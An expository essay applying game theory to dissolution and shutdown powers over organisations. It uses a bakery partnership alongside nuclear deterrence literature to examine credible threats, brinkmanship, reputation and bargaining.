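# Whether a Rarely Usable Dissolution or Shutdown Power Can Deter

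## The power, the threat and the credibility problem

A dissolution power is a legal right to end an organisation's existence, and a shutdown power is a legal right to halt an actor's operations. Some constitutions let a head of state dissolve parliament, banking statutes let supervisors close banks, and company law and private contracts let shareholders or partners wind up firms. Many of these are reserve powers, which their holders keep for exceptional cases. The party with the right is the powerholder, and the party that would cease to exist or operate is the target.

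A powerholder with the right to dissolve a target can exercise it, or can leave the target in place and use the prospect of dissolution to influence its conduct. This influence is in doubt when the powerholder depends on the target, because dissolution would then hurt both. A target that knows this may conclude that the powerholder will never dissolve it. In that case the power is a paper right, which exists in law but does not change the target's conduct.

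Suppose a man and a woman own a bakery together. He runs it day to day, and she owns two cafés that buy all their bread from it. Their partnership agreement lets her wind up the firm if he breaks certain rules, including a ban on using the ovens for private orders. He knows that if she used this power, her cafés would have no bread on Monday and she would owe damages to customers whose contracts she had broken.

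For the clause to matter, she needs legal authority, practical ability and willingness. Her authority depends on what the agreement covers. Her ability depends on what would happen if she invoked the clause. If he holds the keys, the passwords and the customers' telephone numbers, he could reopen under another name within a week, and her valid right would do him little harm. Her willingness depends on what she would prefer once he had broken the rule. The political scientist Frank Zagare, in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, makes a related distinction between a capable threat, which would leave the threatened party worse off than if it had behaved, and a credible threat, which the threatener would find it rational to carry out. In his models, a capable threat is necessary for deterrence but does not guarantee it.

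### Deterrence and compellence

She might want the clause for either deterrence or compellence. Deterrence uses the prospect of a penalty to keep someone from acting, as when she wants him never to start taking private orders. Compellence uses it to make someone act or stop acting, as when he has taken private orders for months and she wants him to stop. The economist Thomas Schelling coined the word "compellence" in the 1960s. Biddle (2020) explains in *Coercion Theory* that a deterrer imposes the penalty if the other side acts, while a compeller usually imposes it until the other side complies.

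Dissolution is poorly suited to the "until" form of threat, in which punishment continues until the target gives in, because a firm that no longer exists cannot give in. A daily fine fits this form better because it can stop when the target complies. Biddle, following Schelling, makes the same point about hostages: the power to hurt usually works best when held in reserve, and a kidnapper who kills the hostage has nothing left to bargain with. A powerholder who wants to compel a firm must therefore rely on the threat of dissolution alone or on a lesser step.

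Compellence also seems hard in general. Biddle reports a review by Alexander Downes of five empirical studies, which put the success rate of coercion between states at only about 35 per cent. That figure comes from disputes backed by military force and does not carry over to partnership agreements or parliaments, but the reason behind it probably does. A target can comply with a deterrent threat by carrying on as before, but to comply with a compellent one it must visibly give something up.

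### The basic game

A small game makes the credibility problem exact. The target moves first and either complies or commits a violation. After a violation, the powerholder either tolerates it or uses the power to punish it. Compliance gives each side a payoff of 0, and the other payoffs are measured relative to that.

| Outcome | Target | Powerholder |
|---|---|---|
| Target complies | 0 | 0 |
| Target violates, powerholder tolerates | +2 | −3 |
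| Target violates, powerholder punishes | −40 | −30 |

The cost of use is everything the powerholder loses by using the power. Here it is 30, made up of 22 in lost services (the bread) and 8 in damages for breach of contract. The units could be thousands of pounds.

We can solve the game by starting with the last move. After a violation, the powerholder loses 3 if it tolerates the violation and 30 if it uses its power, so it tolerates the violation. The target can foresee this, so it chooses between 0 for complying and +2 for an unpunished violation, and it violates. The powerholder ends up with −3, even though using its power would make the target lose twenty times what it stands to gain.

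Write *C* for the cost of use and *H* for the harm that the powerholder suffers by tolerating the violation. In this game the threat is credible only if

*C* < *H*.

Here the powerholder would lose 30 by using the power and only 3 by tolerating the violation. The target's loss does not appear in the condition, so a harsher penalty does not make the threat more credible. If the penalty rose from 40 to 400, the powerholder would still prefer −3 to −30, and the target would still violate. For the threat to become credible, the powerholder would have to lose less by using the power or care more about the violation.

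The table gives the powerholder −30 after punishment, not −33, because dissolution in this game also ends the violation's harm, *H*. If the harm is already done and irreversible, the powerholder gets −3 without punishing and −33 after punishing. Punishing that violation alone then leaves the powerholder worse off at any positive cost of use, so any case for punishing has to rest on future harm.

*Fear, Appeasement, and the Effectiveness of Deterrence* (2017) presents a model in which a defender fears what a challenger will do later. Even a very minor transgression can then serve as a test of the challenger's intentions, which makes the threat to answer it with war credible. Using the numbers above, suppose the baker's private orders were a sign that he might later empty the firm's account, costing his partner 100. If tolerating the orders raised the chance of that by more than 27 percentage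 points, she would expect to lose more than 30 by doing nothing, and winding up the firm would be the better choice. *H* should therefore include the future harm that the violation leads the powerholder to expect, as well as the immediate loss.

Scholars of war have long used this game. Quackenbush (2010), in *Deterrence theory*, describes what he calls a typical classical model, in which a challenger decides whether to attack and a defender then concedes or fights. The challenger likes an uncontested gain best, the defender likes the status quo best, and both like conflict least. The payoffs above have the same order, with the target as the challenger and the powerholder as the defender. Quackenbush also concludes that if the challenger knows the defender would concede, it attacks and deterrence fails.

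### Subgame perfection and the chain store

On another reading of the table, deterrence seems at first to work. Suppose the powerholder announces that it will punish any violation, and the target believes it. The target complies, because 0 is better than −40. The powerholder never has to act, so it loses nothing by making the announcement. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its own plan while the other kept to its plan.

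If the target did violate, the powerholder would have to choose −30 over −3 to carry out its threat. Subgame perfection rules out such plans by requiring that every threat be worth carrying out when the time comes, even at points the players never expect to reach. In the basic game, the only pair of plans that passes this test is for the target to violate and the powerholder to tolerate it. Reinhard Selten introduced the test in 1965, according to the online economics library Econlib, and later shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics with John Nash and John Harsanyi.

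One might object that real powerholders face more than one violation. A powerholder might not give up 30 to stop one run of private orders, but she might give up that much to deter the managers of five other firms in which she has a share. *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974), a working paper that a journal published in 1978, examines this kind of reasoning through a game between a fictitious chain store and its potential competitors. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) gives a convenient account of the game.

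The chain has a branch in each of 20 towns. Each town has one local rival, and the rivals decide one after another whether to open a competing shop. Everyone sees all earlier decisions. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town. If the rival enters, the chain earns 2 by sharing the market peacefully and 0 by starting a price war. The rival prefers peaceful entry to staying out, and staying out to a price war.

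Intuitively, the chain should fight a few price wars early on. In Trockel's example, if the chain fights the first seven entrants and this deters the next nine, it has earned 9 × 5 = 45 by the sixteenth town, more than the 20 × 2 = 40 it would earn by sharing peacefully in all 20 towns.

Reasoning backward from the last town shows that the chain's plan to deter rivals by fighting fails. In the twentieth town, the chain has no later rival to deter, so it shares the market, and the last rival enters. In the nineteenth town, a price war could deter only the twentieth rival, who will enter regardless, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so all 20 rivals enter and the chain never fights.

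Selten saw a "disturbing disagreement" between the theory's clear answer and how well-informed people could plausibly be expected to play, and he did not take that answer as advice. He thought explaining the disagreement would require an account of limited rationality. He also warned readers not to mistake the story for a model of a real situation. The result depends on the strong assumptions that the number of towns is fixed, everybody knows the payoffs, and nobody doubts anybody else's reasoning. Later economists found that a little doubt about the chain's payoffs or options can restore deterrence.

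Whether deterrence succeeds also depends on the number of moves. Zagare applies the same perfection test to a game with one more step, in which the challenger can make a demand, the defender resists or concedes, and a challenger who meets resistance then holds firm or backs down. If conflict is again the worst outcome for both, the challenger would back down at the last step, so the defender can safely resist. The challenger foresees this and makes no demand. Deterrence succeeds even though the defender would rather concede than fight. If the challenger would instead rather fight than back down, the defender concedes and deterrence fails.

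Something similar could happen at the bakery if winding up the firm took a month's notice. Once she served notice, he would have a month to stop the private orders and save the firm, and with 40 at stake he would have a strong reason to do so. This would work only if she could not withdraw the notice. If she could, he would continue the private orders and wait for her to back down, and they would be back in the basic game.

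### A paper right, or a chance that is large enough

People tend to give one of two answers about whether such a power can deter. The sceptical answer is that a power is a right in name only if using it would harm its holder more than the violation does. Quackenbush argues that if the defender prefers conceding to conflict, and the challenger knows it, the challenger has no reason to believe the threat. He accepts that deterrence can work, since some defenders do prefer to fight, but he attributes this to their preference rather than the size of the weapon. He also cites evidence that states without nuclear weapons do not appear cautious in their hostile behaviour towards states that have them, which suggests that possessing enormous destructive power is not enough to frighten opponents.

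The opposite answer is that a threat need not be certain to deter. Quackenbush quotes a well-known form of it from the literature on nuclear weapons, where structural theorists such as Kenneth Waltz argue that the mere possibility of retaliation is enough, given what retaliation would mean. The basic game shows how far this could go. Let *p* be the chance, in the target's eyes, that the powerholder will punish. A target that weighs gains and losses by their averages complies when

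2(1 − *p*) − 40*p* < 0,

which is to say when *p* is above 2/42, or about 4.8 per cent. The baker does not have to believe that his partner will probably wind up the firm. One chance in twenty would do.

The chance needed to deter a violation depends on how much the target would gain from it. If the gain were 20 instead of 2, the chance would have to exceed 20/60, or one in three. A target that already expects to fail has little to lose, so it may ignore a risk that would deter a healthy one.

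The two answers are closer than they look. The sceptics are right about the basic game, where both sides know every payoff and neither makes mistakes. The chance of punishment there is exactly zero, so the expected penalty is also zero, however large the penalty itself. Once the target has any doubt, the size of the penalty matters, and with a loss of 400 the chance of punishment needed to deter falls to about half of one per cent. Quackenbush himself notes that when a challenger does not know the defender's preferences, credibility becomes the challenger's estimate, anywhere between 0 and 1, of the chance that the defender would rather fight.

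So the disagreement is mostly about what a real target would base its estimate of the chance of punishment on, and whether that estimate would stay above the threshold. The estimate might come from uncertainty about the powerholder's temper or how much using the power would hurt it, or from brinkmanship, in which one side raises a risk of shared disaster that neither fully controls. A sceptic can reply that a target that has seen the powerholder tolerate ten violations will not put the chance of punishment for the eleventh as high as one in twenty.

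### Why non-use is ambiguous evidence

Counting how often powerholders use their powers does not show whether those powers deter, because even a century without a dissolution is consistent with either answer. If a power deters perfectly, the target never commits a violation and the powerholder never has occasion to act. If nobody fears the power, the target violates freely, but the powerholder still does not act because it prefers a payoff of −3 to one of −30.

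Counting violations as well helps a little. Frequent, open and unpunished violations strongly suggest that the power does not deter. But an absence of violations does not prove that it does, because the target may never have wanted to break the rules. Violations can also stay hidden, and the two sides may disagree about whether an act was a violation.

It is also unsafe to look only at cases where someone made an explicit threat. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon, 2002) examines a dispute over international crises in which one state threatened another and a third tried to protect the threatened state. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett counted 58 such crises and judged that the deterrent threat had succeeded in 34. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reread the same evidence, accepted only 10 cases as real attempts at deterrence, and found at most two successes.

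Much of that argument was about how to read historical documents, but Fearon traces the gap to how crises start. A state that expects firm resistance usually does not start a crisis. If it starts one anyway, it probably wants the prize badly enough to risk a fight, and a further threat is unlikely to stop it. In a collection of crises, the most credible threats will therefore tend to fail most often, even if credible threats are very good at preventing crises. Lebow and Stein kept the cases with credible threats and dropped many others, so on Fearon's account they should have expected mostly failures.

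Any list of stand-offs over dissolution or shutdown would have the same bias, because it would include only the targets that the power had failed to deter and omit those it had restrained. It would be more informative to compare a target's conduct when the power exists and when it does not, for instance before and after a legislature grants or repeals it. Any records of what the target's leaders said to one another while deciding whether to break a rule would be better still.

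## Theory: threats carried by chance and by reputation

In the basic game, deterrence fails because a powerholder facing a violation would have to give up 30 to avoid losing 3. There are two well-known ways around this. Schelling and the political scientist Robert Powell studied threats in which the powerholder only creates a risk of disaster, and chance determines whether the disaster happens. Other economists studied powerholders who make the final decision themselves but also care what later targets will learn from it.

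### Leaving the last step to chance

*Randomization of Promises and Threats* and the chapter after it (Schelling, 1980) consider threats whose punishment would hurt both sides. Someone who announces that he *may* carry out such a threat admits that the decision is still his, and his opponent can guess how he will decide. Schelling saw an exception when the final decision is partly outside the threatener's control. The threat then becomes "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure". The uncertainty can come from accidents, third parties or flaws in how a government makes decisions.

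Schelling's simplest example has two people in a boat. If one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other won't believe him. If he rocks the boat so that it might tip over, the other has something to fear. Schelling also imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a war if a certain number comes up. Its owner cannot stop it until the enemy has met his demands. The owner never has to decide to start the war, so the threat can work even if the enemy knows he would decide against it.

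At the bakery, the chance could come from the bank that financed the ovens. Suppose the loan agreement lets the bank call in the loan if it learns of private orders, and that this would close the firm. The woman reports the orders. The bank's credit committee then meets every month until they stop, with a 7 per cent chance at each meeting that it calls in the loan. She hopes it will not, but she has no vote, so she only has to be willing to make the report.

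### The range of workable risk

Let *p* be the chance of dissolution each time the powerholder exposes both sides to the risk. Suppose the target has committed the violation and the powerholder imposes this risk before the target can respond. If the firm survives, the target can either retreat, which returns both sides' payoffs to 0, or persist and face the same risk once more. If the firm survives again, the powerholder gives up and the target keeps its gain of 2.

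A powerholder that expects the target to retreat after the first risk loses 30*p* on average by starting it, and 3 by tolerating the violation. It gains from starting the risk when

30*p* < 3,

so *p* must be under 10 per cent. The target gets 0 by retreating. By holding on, it takes the same gamble as in the basic game, keeping 2 if the firm survives and losing 40 if it does not. The same threshold therefore applies, and it retreats when *p* is above about 4.8 per cent.

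The bank's 7 per cent lies inside this range. The woman loses 2.1 on average by making the report, less than the 3 she would lose by doing nothing. The man would lose about 0.9 on average by holding on through another meeting, so he stops the private orders. If he had foreseen this, he would not have started them, because even a violation followed by a quick retreat would have exposed him to one meeting, with an average loss of 2.8.

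With *G* for the target's gain from the violation, *L* for its loss from dissolution, and *H* and *C* as before for the powerholder's harm and its cost of use, the workable range is

*G*/(*G* + *L*) < *p* < *H*/*C*.

Some value of *p* satisfies this condition as long as the cost of use is below 63, whereas a plain threat of dissolution was credible only if the cost was below 3. The target's loss had no effect on the credibility of the plain threat, but it matters here because a larger loss lowers the risk needed to change the target's behavior.

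The range narrows if the target cannot fully undo the violation. Suppose 1 of the 3 units of harm is permanent. The powerholder can then save only 2 units by making the target retreat, so it will accept a risk of at most 2/30, or 6.7 per cent. Once a little more than half of the harm is permanent, the highest risk the powerholder would accept is below the lowest that would move the target, so no value of *p* works.

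The target's speed also matters, because the punishment may strike before the target has had a chance to comply. Schelling compares this problem to a watchdog that may bite people who are not trespassing. The calculation above assumes that an early strike is as likely as one after a refusal. If it were twice as likely, the powerholder's limit would fall to 5 per cent and the range would almost vanish. If it were only a tenth as likely, the powerholder could threaten nearly certain dissolution if the target refused. A powerholder relying on chance therefore benefits from giving the target a quick and clear way to comply.

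Schelling also preferred small risks because the powerholder may have misjudged the target. The threat of prison, for example, may not deter burglars who steal for fun rather than money. Suppose the powerholder could bind itself to dissolve any violator. If the target would ignore the threat with probability *P*, the powerholder's average loss from making it would be 30*P*, so the threat is worth making only if *P* is below 10 per cent. If the powerholder could instead bind itself to a 5 per cent chance of dissolution, its average loss from a failed threat would be only 4.35, and the threat would be worth making with *P* as high as 69 per cent.

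### Whether the target expects another risk

All this assumes that the target believes the powerholder will run the risk again. By the time the target answers, he has already survived one meeting, so only the risk of another can make him retreat. If he thinks there will be no further meeting, he can keep the private orders and his gain of 2.

If the powerholder must choose each time whether to renew the risk, the target has reason to doubt that she will. Suppose both sides know that she can renew it at most five times. After the fifth renewal he would have nothing left to fear and would not give in, so she would gain nothing from that renewal. He would then not give in after the fourth either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier renewal, as it does for the chain store, so she never starts.

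With no fixed limit, two opposite patterns are both consistent with subgame perfection. In one, he expects her to renew the risk until he retreats, so he retreats at once, and she is willing to renew it because she expects him to retreat. In the other, he expects her to stop, so he holds on, and she has no reason to renew the risk because he would not retreat. The payoffs do not determine which pattern they will follow.

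The bank's committee avoids this difficulty because its meetings continue whether or not she still wants them to. For the same reason, Schelling recommends creating a risk that only the other side can end, by withdrawing. Otherwise the confrontation may turn into a contest of nerves. But such a risk is dangerous if the target misunderstands the demand or cannot meet it. At 7 per cent a month, the bakery has about a 58 per cent chance of closing within a year.

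A target that expects to face several more risks will retreat at a lower *p*. If it expects five more before the powerholder would give up, a 1 per cent chance each time is just enough to make it retreat, because the combined chance is about 4.9 per cent.

### Why announcing a lottery is not enough

The powerholder may seem not to need the bank. She could announce that if he takes private orders, she will roll a twenty-sided die and wind up the firm if it shows a 1. That 5 per cent chance is just above what is needed to deter him.

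If the die shows a 1, she must still decide whether to wind up the firm. Winding it up would lose her 30 and ignoring the die only 3, so she ignores the die. He can foresee this and puts the chance of dissolution at zero. The announced lottery has the same fault as the full threat, since both depend on her choosing the worse outcome for herself. Schelling similarly argues that a government cannot raise the risk of war by telling its enemy that it was 2 per cent ready to fight yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today. It has to do something that makes both sides less sure they can keep control.

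This difference also bears on the sceptic's argument that a target will stop fearing a powerholder that has tolerated ten violations. Ten deliberate acts of tolerance are strong evidence of what the powerholder prefers, but escaping a real risk ten times is much weaker evidence that the risk was small. Schelling compares such a risk to Russian roulette, where surviving one round does not show that the game is safe. At a risk of 7 per cent a month, the bakery has almost an even chance of surviving ten meetings.

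Schelling's reply is weaker if the target doubts that there is any risk. Suppose the man thinks it equally likely that the monthly risk is 10 per cent or zero, so that his overall estimate is 5 per cent. After ten months without incident, he should lower that estimate to about 2.6 per cent, which is no longer enough to deter him.

### Powell's contest of resolve

Powell turned Schelling's idea into a series of formal models. *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (Powell, 1987; MAD is mutually assured destruction) treats a nuclear crisis as a bargaining game in which the sides do not know everything about each other. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell, 2003) explains the logic in words. Neither state can credibly threaten to launch a nuclear attack that would bring about its own destruction, but each can take steps that make nuclear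 war more likely. They keep raising this shared risk until one backs down or events get out of control.

Powell defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike that it would run to prevail. Resolve rises with the value of winning and the loss from giving way, and falls as the disaster gets worse. In the basic game, the powerholder's resolve is 10 per cent and the target's is 4.8 per cent. The powerholder is more resolute even though using its power would harm it ten times as much as the violation would.

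Powell argues that there is no crisis if both sides know which of them is more resolute. The less resolute side knows that its opponent would always go further, so it gives way at the start. Under this argument, the target in the basic game never commits the violation. The payoffs are the same as before, but the powerholder, which could previously choose only between tolerance and dissolution, can now also choose a risk in between.

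The advantage can pass to the target if it prepares for dissolution. Suppose the man finds premises where he could reopen quickly, cutting his loss from 40 to 10. His resolve rises to 2/12, or about 17 per cent, and exceeds hers. Powell reaches similar conclusions about missile defence. He expects it to give the United States somewhat more freedom of action and to make a hostile state more likely to back down. But unless the defences are extremely effective, he also expects them to raise the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States, because the United States would press its interests harder in a crisis.

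Crises happen when the balance of resolve is uncertain and each side thinks the other will probably give way. The man may know his own resolve but not whether the cafés could survive without his bread. If he wrongly thinks they could not, he will underestimate how much giving way would hurt her or overestimate how much more the closure would, and may hold on by mistake.

*Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell, 1988) analyses a game in which neither side knows the other's resolve. The more resolute state may lose, and a state may even become less likely to prevail as its resolve increases. Powell concludes that describing brinkmanship simply as a contest of resolve is misleading.

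Temperament may matter too. McDermott, in *International Security*, attributes the leverage leaders get from chance partly to differences in their risk tolerance, emotional self-control and resilience. Seibt (2026) applies Schelling's idea to Taiwan and sees merit in it, but calls it a precarious strategy because it relies on Chinese leaders' calculations and assumptions. A powerholder that leaves something to chance likewise depends a good deal on the target's judgement.

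### Small violations

A target can make the powerholder's task harder by breaking the rule in steps too small to set off the threatened response. *Credible Commitments*, a text on deterrence, calls this "salami tactics". Suppose the man divides his private orders into ten slices, each worth 0.2 to him and harming her by 0.3. The losses from dissolution stay at 40 and 30.

She will now accept a risk only if 30*p* is below 0.3, so her limit is 1 per cent. He retreats from one slice when 0.2(1 − *p*) is below 40*p*, which happens when *p* is above about 0.5 per cent.

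| How the target divides the violation | Lowest risk that moves the target | Highest risk the powerholder will run |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 4.8% | 10% |
| Ten slices | 0.5% | 1% |
| One hundred slices | 0.05% | 0.1% |

In each row the upper limit is about twice the lower one, but the gap shrinks from about five percentage points to half a point and then to a twentieth of a point. The bank's 7 per cent risk suited the whole violation but is about seven times the upper limit for a single slice. The woman would need a way to create a risk of, say, 0.7 per cent, and to know that it was not really 0.3 or 2 per cent.

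That kind of precision seems unlikely. Schelling compares the brink of war to a curved, uneven slope where neither climbers nor onlookers can tell exactly how likely a fall is. An uncertainty of one or two percentage points may be harmless when the range is 4.8 to 10 per cent, but it covers the whole range when the violation comes in ten slices.

She has a better answer to the first slice if she believes that tolerating it will lead to the other nine. Her harm from doing nothing is then 3 again and her limit returns to 10 per cent, by the same reasoning about future harm as in the basic game. He will try to prevent that belief by making each slice look like the final one, and a rule that names a definite limit makes that harder.

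### The stability–instability paradox

The stability–instability paradox in nuclear strategy also concerns small violations. Stability at the nuclear level can make minor conflicts more likely, because each side may feel freer to start one when both are confident that it cannot grow into a nuclear war.

In Trager's model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2024), each side's incentive to strike first depends on the other's ability to hit back. Instability, meaning the temptation to launch a nuclear first strike, makes conventional war much less likely in the model. Powell reaches a related result in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), where using more military power also creates more risk. The more likely the balance of resolve is to favour the defender, the less power the challenger uses.

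The same trade-off applies to a dissolution power. Suppose the bank commits to never calling in a loan over minor breaches. The firm is less likely to be closed by accident, but the man can take a few private orders without fear. Safeguards such as second signatures and waiting periods may have this effect when they remove the chance that a small dispute ends in dissolution.

More risk does not always strengthen deterrence, however. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models a defender that chooses how heavily to arm and a challenger that decides whether to challenge it. If challenged, the defender gives way or fights. A fight can end in victory for either side or in an accidental nuclear war. Added danger makes fighting worse for both sides, which helps deter the challenger but may also lead the defender to give way. At the bakery, a 12 per cent risk would frighten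 the man more than a 7 per cent risk, but at 12 per cent the woman would not make the report. The more she would lose from closure, the less willing she is to report, so he will underestimate her resolve if he overestimates her loss.

Schram also finds that the danger depends on how long a fight lasts. If *w* is the defender's chance of winning a conventional fight, the chance that the fight ends in nuclear war is

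*n* / (*n* + *α*/[*w*(1 − *w*)]),

where *n* is the rate of nuclear accidents and *α* sets how fast conventional fights end. With *n* = 0.2 and *α* = 1, the chance is 4.8 per cent for evenly matched sides and 1.8 per cent if one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning. States therefore have a reason to finish quickly, which Schram offers as an explanation for the speed and force with which the Soviet Union put down the Hungarian uprising of 1956. A target might likewise commit its whole violation at once, before the risk has had time to build up.

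*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) treats brinkmanship and the stability–instability paradox as separate models of a crisis and argues that they apply in different circumstances. Which model fits a powerholder's threat depends largely on whether a minor dispute can set off a process that the powerholder cannot stop.

### Reputation

Powerholders can also deter by being known for punishing. In Selten's chain-store game, reasoning backward from the last town had ruled this out. In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed how it could work if the rivals don't know the chain's preferences for certain.

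In Kreps and Wilson's version, there is a small chance that the chain is "tough" and prefers a price war to sharing the market. If an ordinary chain shares with one rival, all later rivals enter, because they know a tough chain would have fought. Fighting leaves them unsure which type they face. While many towns remain, an ordinary chain therefore benefits from imitating a tough one, and the early rivals foresee this and stay out. As the last town approaches, a reputation for toughness is worth less, and the ordinary chain becomes less willing to fight for it.

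A small initial suspicion that a powerholder is tough can grow quickly. Suppose targets put the chance that it is tough at 2 per cent, and think an ordinary powerholder would punish a violation 30 per cent of the time to protect its reputation. The first target then faces about a 31 per cent chance of punishment, far above the 4.8 per cent needed to deter it. If it violates anyway and is punished, later targets should raise their estimate of the chance that the powerholder is tough from 2 to about 6.4 per cent.

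An ordinary powerholder would need a reason to punish 30 per cent of the time. In the chain-store game, a price war lowers the chain's payoff by 2 and keeping out one later rival raises it by 3, so keeping out one rival more than offsets one price war. In the basic game, dissolution leaves the powerholder 27 worse off than tolerance, and each later violation it prevents leaves the powerholder 3 better off. The powerholder therefore gains from one dissolution only if it prevents more than nine later violations. If dissolution has only an even chance of preventing each one, there must be more than eighteen potential violations.

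Many powerholders have too few targets for this. If the woman has shares in five other firms and closing the bakery would stop one violation at each, she saves 15 and loses 27. If it would stop two at each, she saves 30, and closing the bakery is worth it. A powerholder with a single target has no others to deter. Dissolving that target would prevent its later violations, but those already count as part of the harm *H* from tolerating the first one.

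When at most nine later violations are at stake, an ordinary powerholder will not punish for the sake of its reputation. Deterrence then requires at least about a 4.8 per cent chance that the powerholder is tough to begin with. But an ordinary powerholder would punish to prevent as few as two later violations if it would lose 15 from each.

Reputation is also more fragile than a threat that relies on chance. In Kreps and Wilson's model, tolerating one violation shows that the powerholder is ordinary. Real observers may attribute the tolerance to something else, such as a weak legal case or a change of leadership, but repeated tolerance should still make them think the powerholder is less likely to act.

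### The objection from perfect deterrence theory

Zagare and D. Marc Kilgour developed perfect deterrence theory because they saw a contradiction in the older work, which they call classical deterrence theory. Zagare illustrates it with the game of Chicken, in which each side can cooperate or defect. Each does best by defecting while the other cooperates, and both do worst if both defect. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, because either side could gain by defecting alone. Zagare argues that classical theorists can explain lasting peace in this game only by assuming that states are rational when others deter them and irrational when they threaten mutual destruction.

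Zagare and Kilgour instead apply subgame perfection throughout and let preferences vary, so that some defenders would rather fight than give way. Zagare also criticises earlier theorists for neglecting how much the challenger values the status quo. If the man needed private orders to pay his rent, and would lose 45 by complying but only 40 from dissolution, even certain dissolution would not deter him.

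This objection is strong against a powerholder that merely announces that it will dissolve the target or roll a die, but much weaker against a risk that is really outside the powerholder's control. The woman who reports the private orders to the bank chooses an average loss of 2.1 over a certain loss of 3, which is rational at the moment she does it, and she never has to choose closure itself. Quackenbush, who favours perfect deterrence theory, grants in *Deterrence theory* that Powell's equilibria pass the perfection test.

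The objection does not defeat reputation models either, because no chain in them acts against its own preferences. An ordinary chain fights early because it expects to gain from later rivals' caution, and a tough chain fights because it prefers to. The tough chain is the kind of defender that Zagare and Kilgour have in mind, and in reputation models a small chance of meeting one can change how everybody else behaves.

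Quackenbush also objects on historical grounds to threats that rely on chance. These threats require that wars can start by accident, and the standard example is the First World War. He cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who examined the evidence from July 1914 and found little support for the claim that events had got out of control. Quackenbush argues that if states go to war only by deliberate choice, the threat of an accidental war is not credible either.

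Trachtenberg's work on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 supports the opposite view. According to Powell, Trachtenberg concluded that leading officials thought nuclear war could come without a cold-blooded decision by either side, accepted some risk of it, and deliberately used this risk to influence Soviet choices. This is evidence of what officials believed, not of how likely an accident was, but deterrence works through beliefs. Powell also cites later research on command systems and accidents, which examined how control might fail in practice.

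The doubt about accidental war applies only partly to dissolution powers. A bank, a court or a divided board can close a firm even if the party that first complained does not want it closed, and this does not require a loss of control over armed forces. The powerholder is more likely to have trouble finding a third party whose decision is uncertain enough to frighten the target but not so likely to go wrong that the powerholder would rather keep quiet.

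## Theory: bargaining and contracts between dependent parties

The right to dissolve a partnership might affect how the partners share its profits even when nobody has broken a rule. If having that right got one partner in a bakery a larger share each year, it would have practical value even if she never used it.

Suppose the two owners have 100 to divide. If she dissolves the firm, she ends up with 20, after finding other bread and paying damages, and he ends up with nothing. Under one standard theory of bargaining she gets 50, and under another she gets 60. Which theory applies depends on how the dissolution would come about.

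### Dividing 100

In alternating-offers bargaining, one side proposes a division and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer, until they agree. Suppose two equally patient sides are dividing 100, which loses 1 per cent of its value with each refusal. The side that makes the first offer gets 50.25 and the other gets 49.75. The second side won't accept less because it could refuse, make the next offer and get 50.25 one round later, which is worth 49.75 now. As the time between offers gets shorter, the first mover's advantage shrinks and the split approaches 50–50.

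Now suppose the woman can also dissolve the firm whenever she has refused an offer. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains why this makes no difference. She may threaten to dissolve it unless she gets 60, but if he refuses, she can get 20 by dissolving it or about 50 by continuing to bargain. She therefore continues, so he can ignore the threat.

Her 20 is an outside option, which is what a party gets by leaving the relationship for good. It guarantees her at least 20 and has no other effect. If leaving were worth 55 to her, he would have to offer her 55 and keep 45. She therefore gets 50 or the value of leaving, whichever is larger.

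John Nash's bargaining solution of 1950 gives a different answer. Each side first receives its disagreement payoff, meaning what it would get if they failed to agree, and they then split the rest equally. If the disagreement payoffs are 20 and 0, the remaining 80 gives each side another 40, so she gets 60 and he gets 40. Formally, her share *x* is the one that maximises

(*x* − 20)(100 − *x*).

On this reading the unused power is worth 10 to her, and on the first it is worth nothing.

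Firms that can move abroad hold an outside option of this kind against their workers. *On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* cites two American cases. Volvo Trucks used the possibility of moving from Virginia to Mexico to get its union to accept much lower wages. Halliburton moved to Mexico after its workers in Maryland rejected its offers. The simple theory predicts that if both sides know what moving is worth to the company, they will reach a deal unless moving is better for the two sides together. Halliburton's move may therefore reflect uncertainty about the company's alternatives.

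### Which division applies

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared impatience and the risk that talks will break down as reasons for settling. Each leads to Nash's solution in the limit, but the disagreement payoffs differ. In their later survey, Binmore and colleagues distinguish three ways of failing to agree. A party may choose to leave, an outside event may end the talks, or the talks may go on forever.

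At the bakery, the split is 50–50 if the woman has to choose dissolution herself. But the bank might call in its loan while the two are still arguing, which would close the firm and leave her with 20 and him with nothing. If fear of this is their main reason to settle, the 20 and 0 are the disagreement payoffs and she gets 60. If the risk of closure and the cost of delay matter equally, the survey's formula gives her 55. A closure she would never choose can therefore raise her share if it might happen anyway, so Schelling's idea of leaving something to chance applies to ordinary terms as well as to punishments.

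She could also get 60 if she could stop the ovens during the dispute and live on the equivalent of 20 while he earned nothing. The relevant payoffs are then what each side receives during the stoppage, as in a strike.

Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, distinguishes reversible from irreversible threats. He uses a simplified version of an Oklahoma case in which a mining company had promised to put back the topsoil on a farmer's land. Restoring it would cost the company $30,000 and was worth only $8,000 to the farmer. If a court gave the farmer the right to insist on restoration, then under Nash's solution the company would pay him $19,000 to give up that right, which is his $8,000 plus half of the $22,000 joint saving. Wickelgren argues that the farmer would get only $8,000. Once the soil is back, the farmer has nothing left to sell,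 so he prefers any offer above $8,000 to carrying out his threat.

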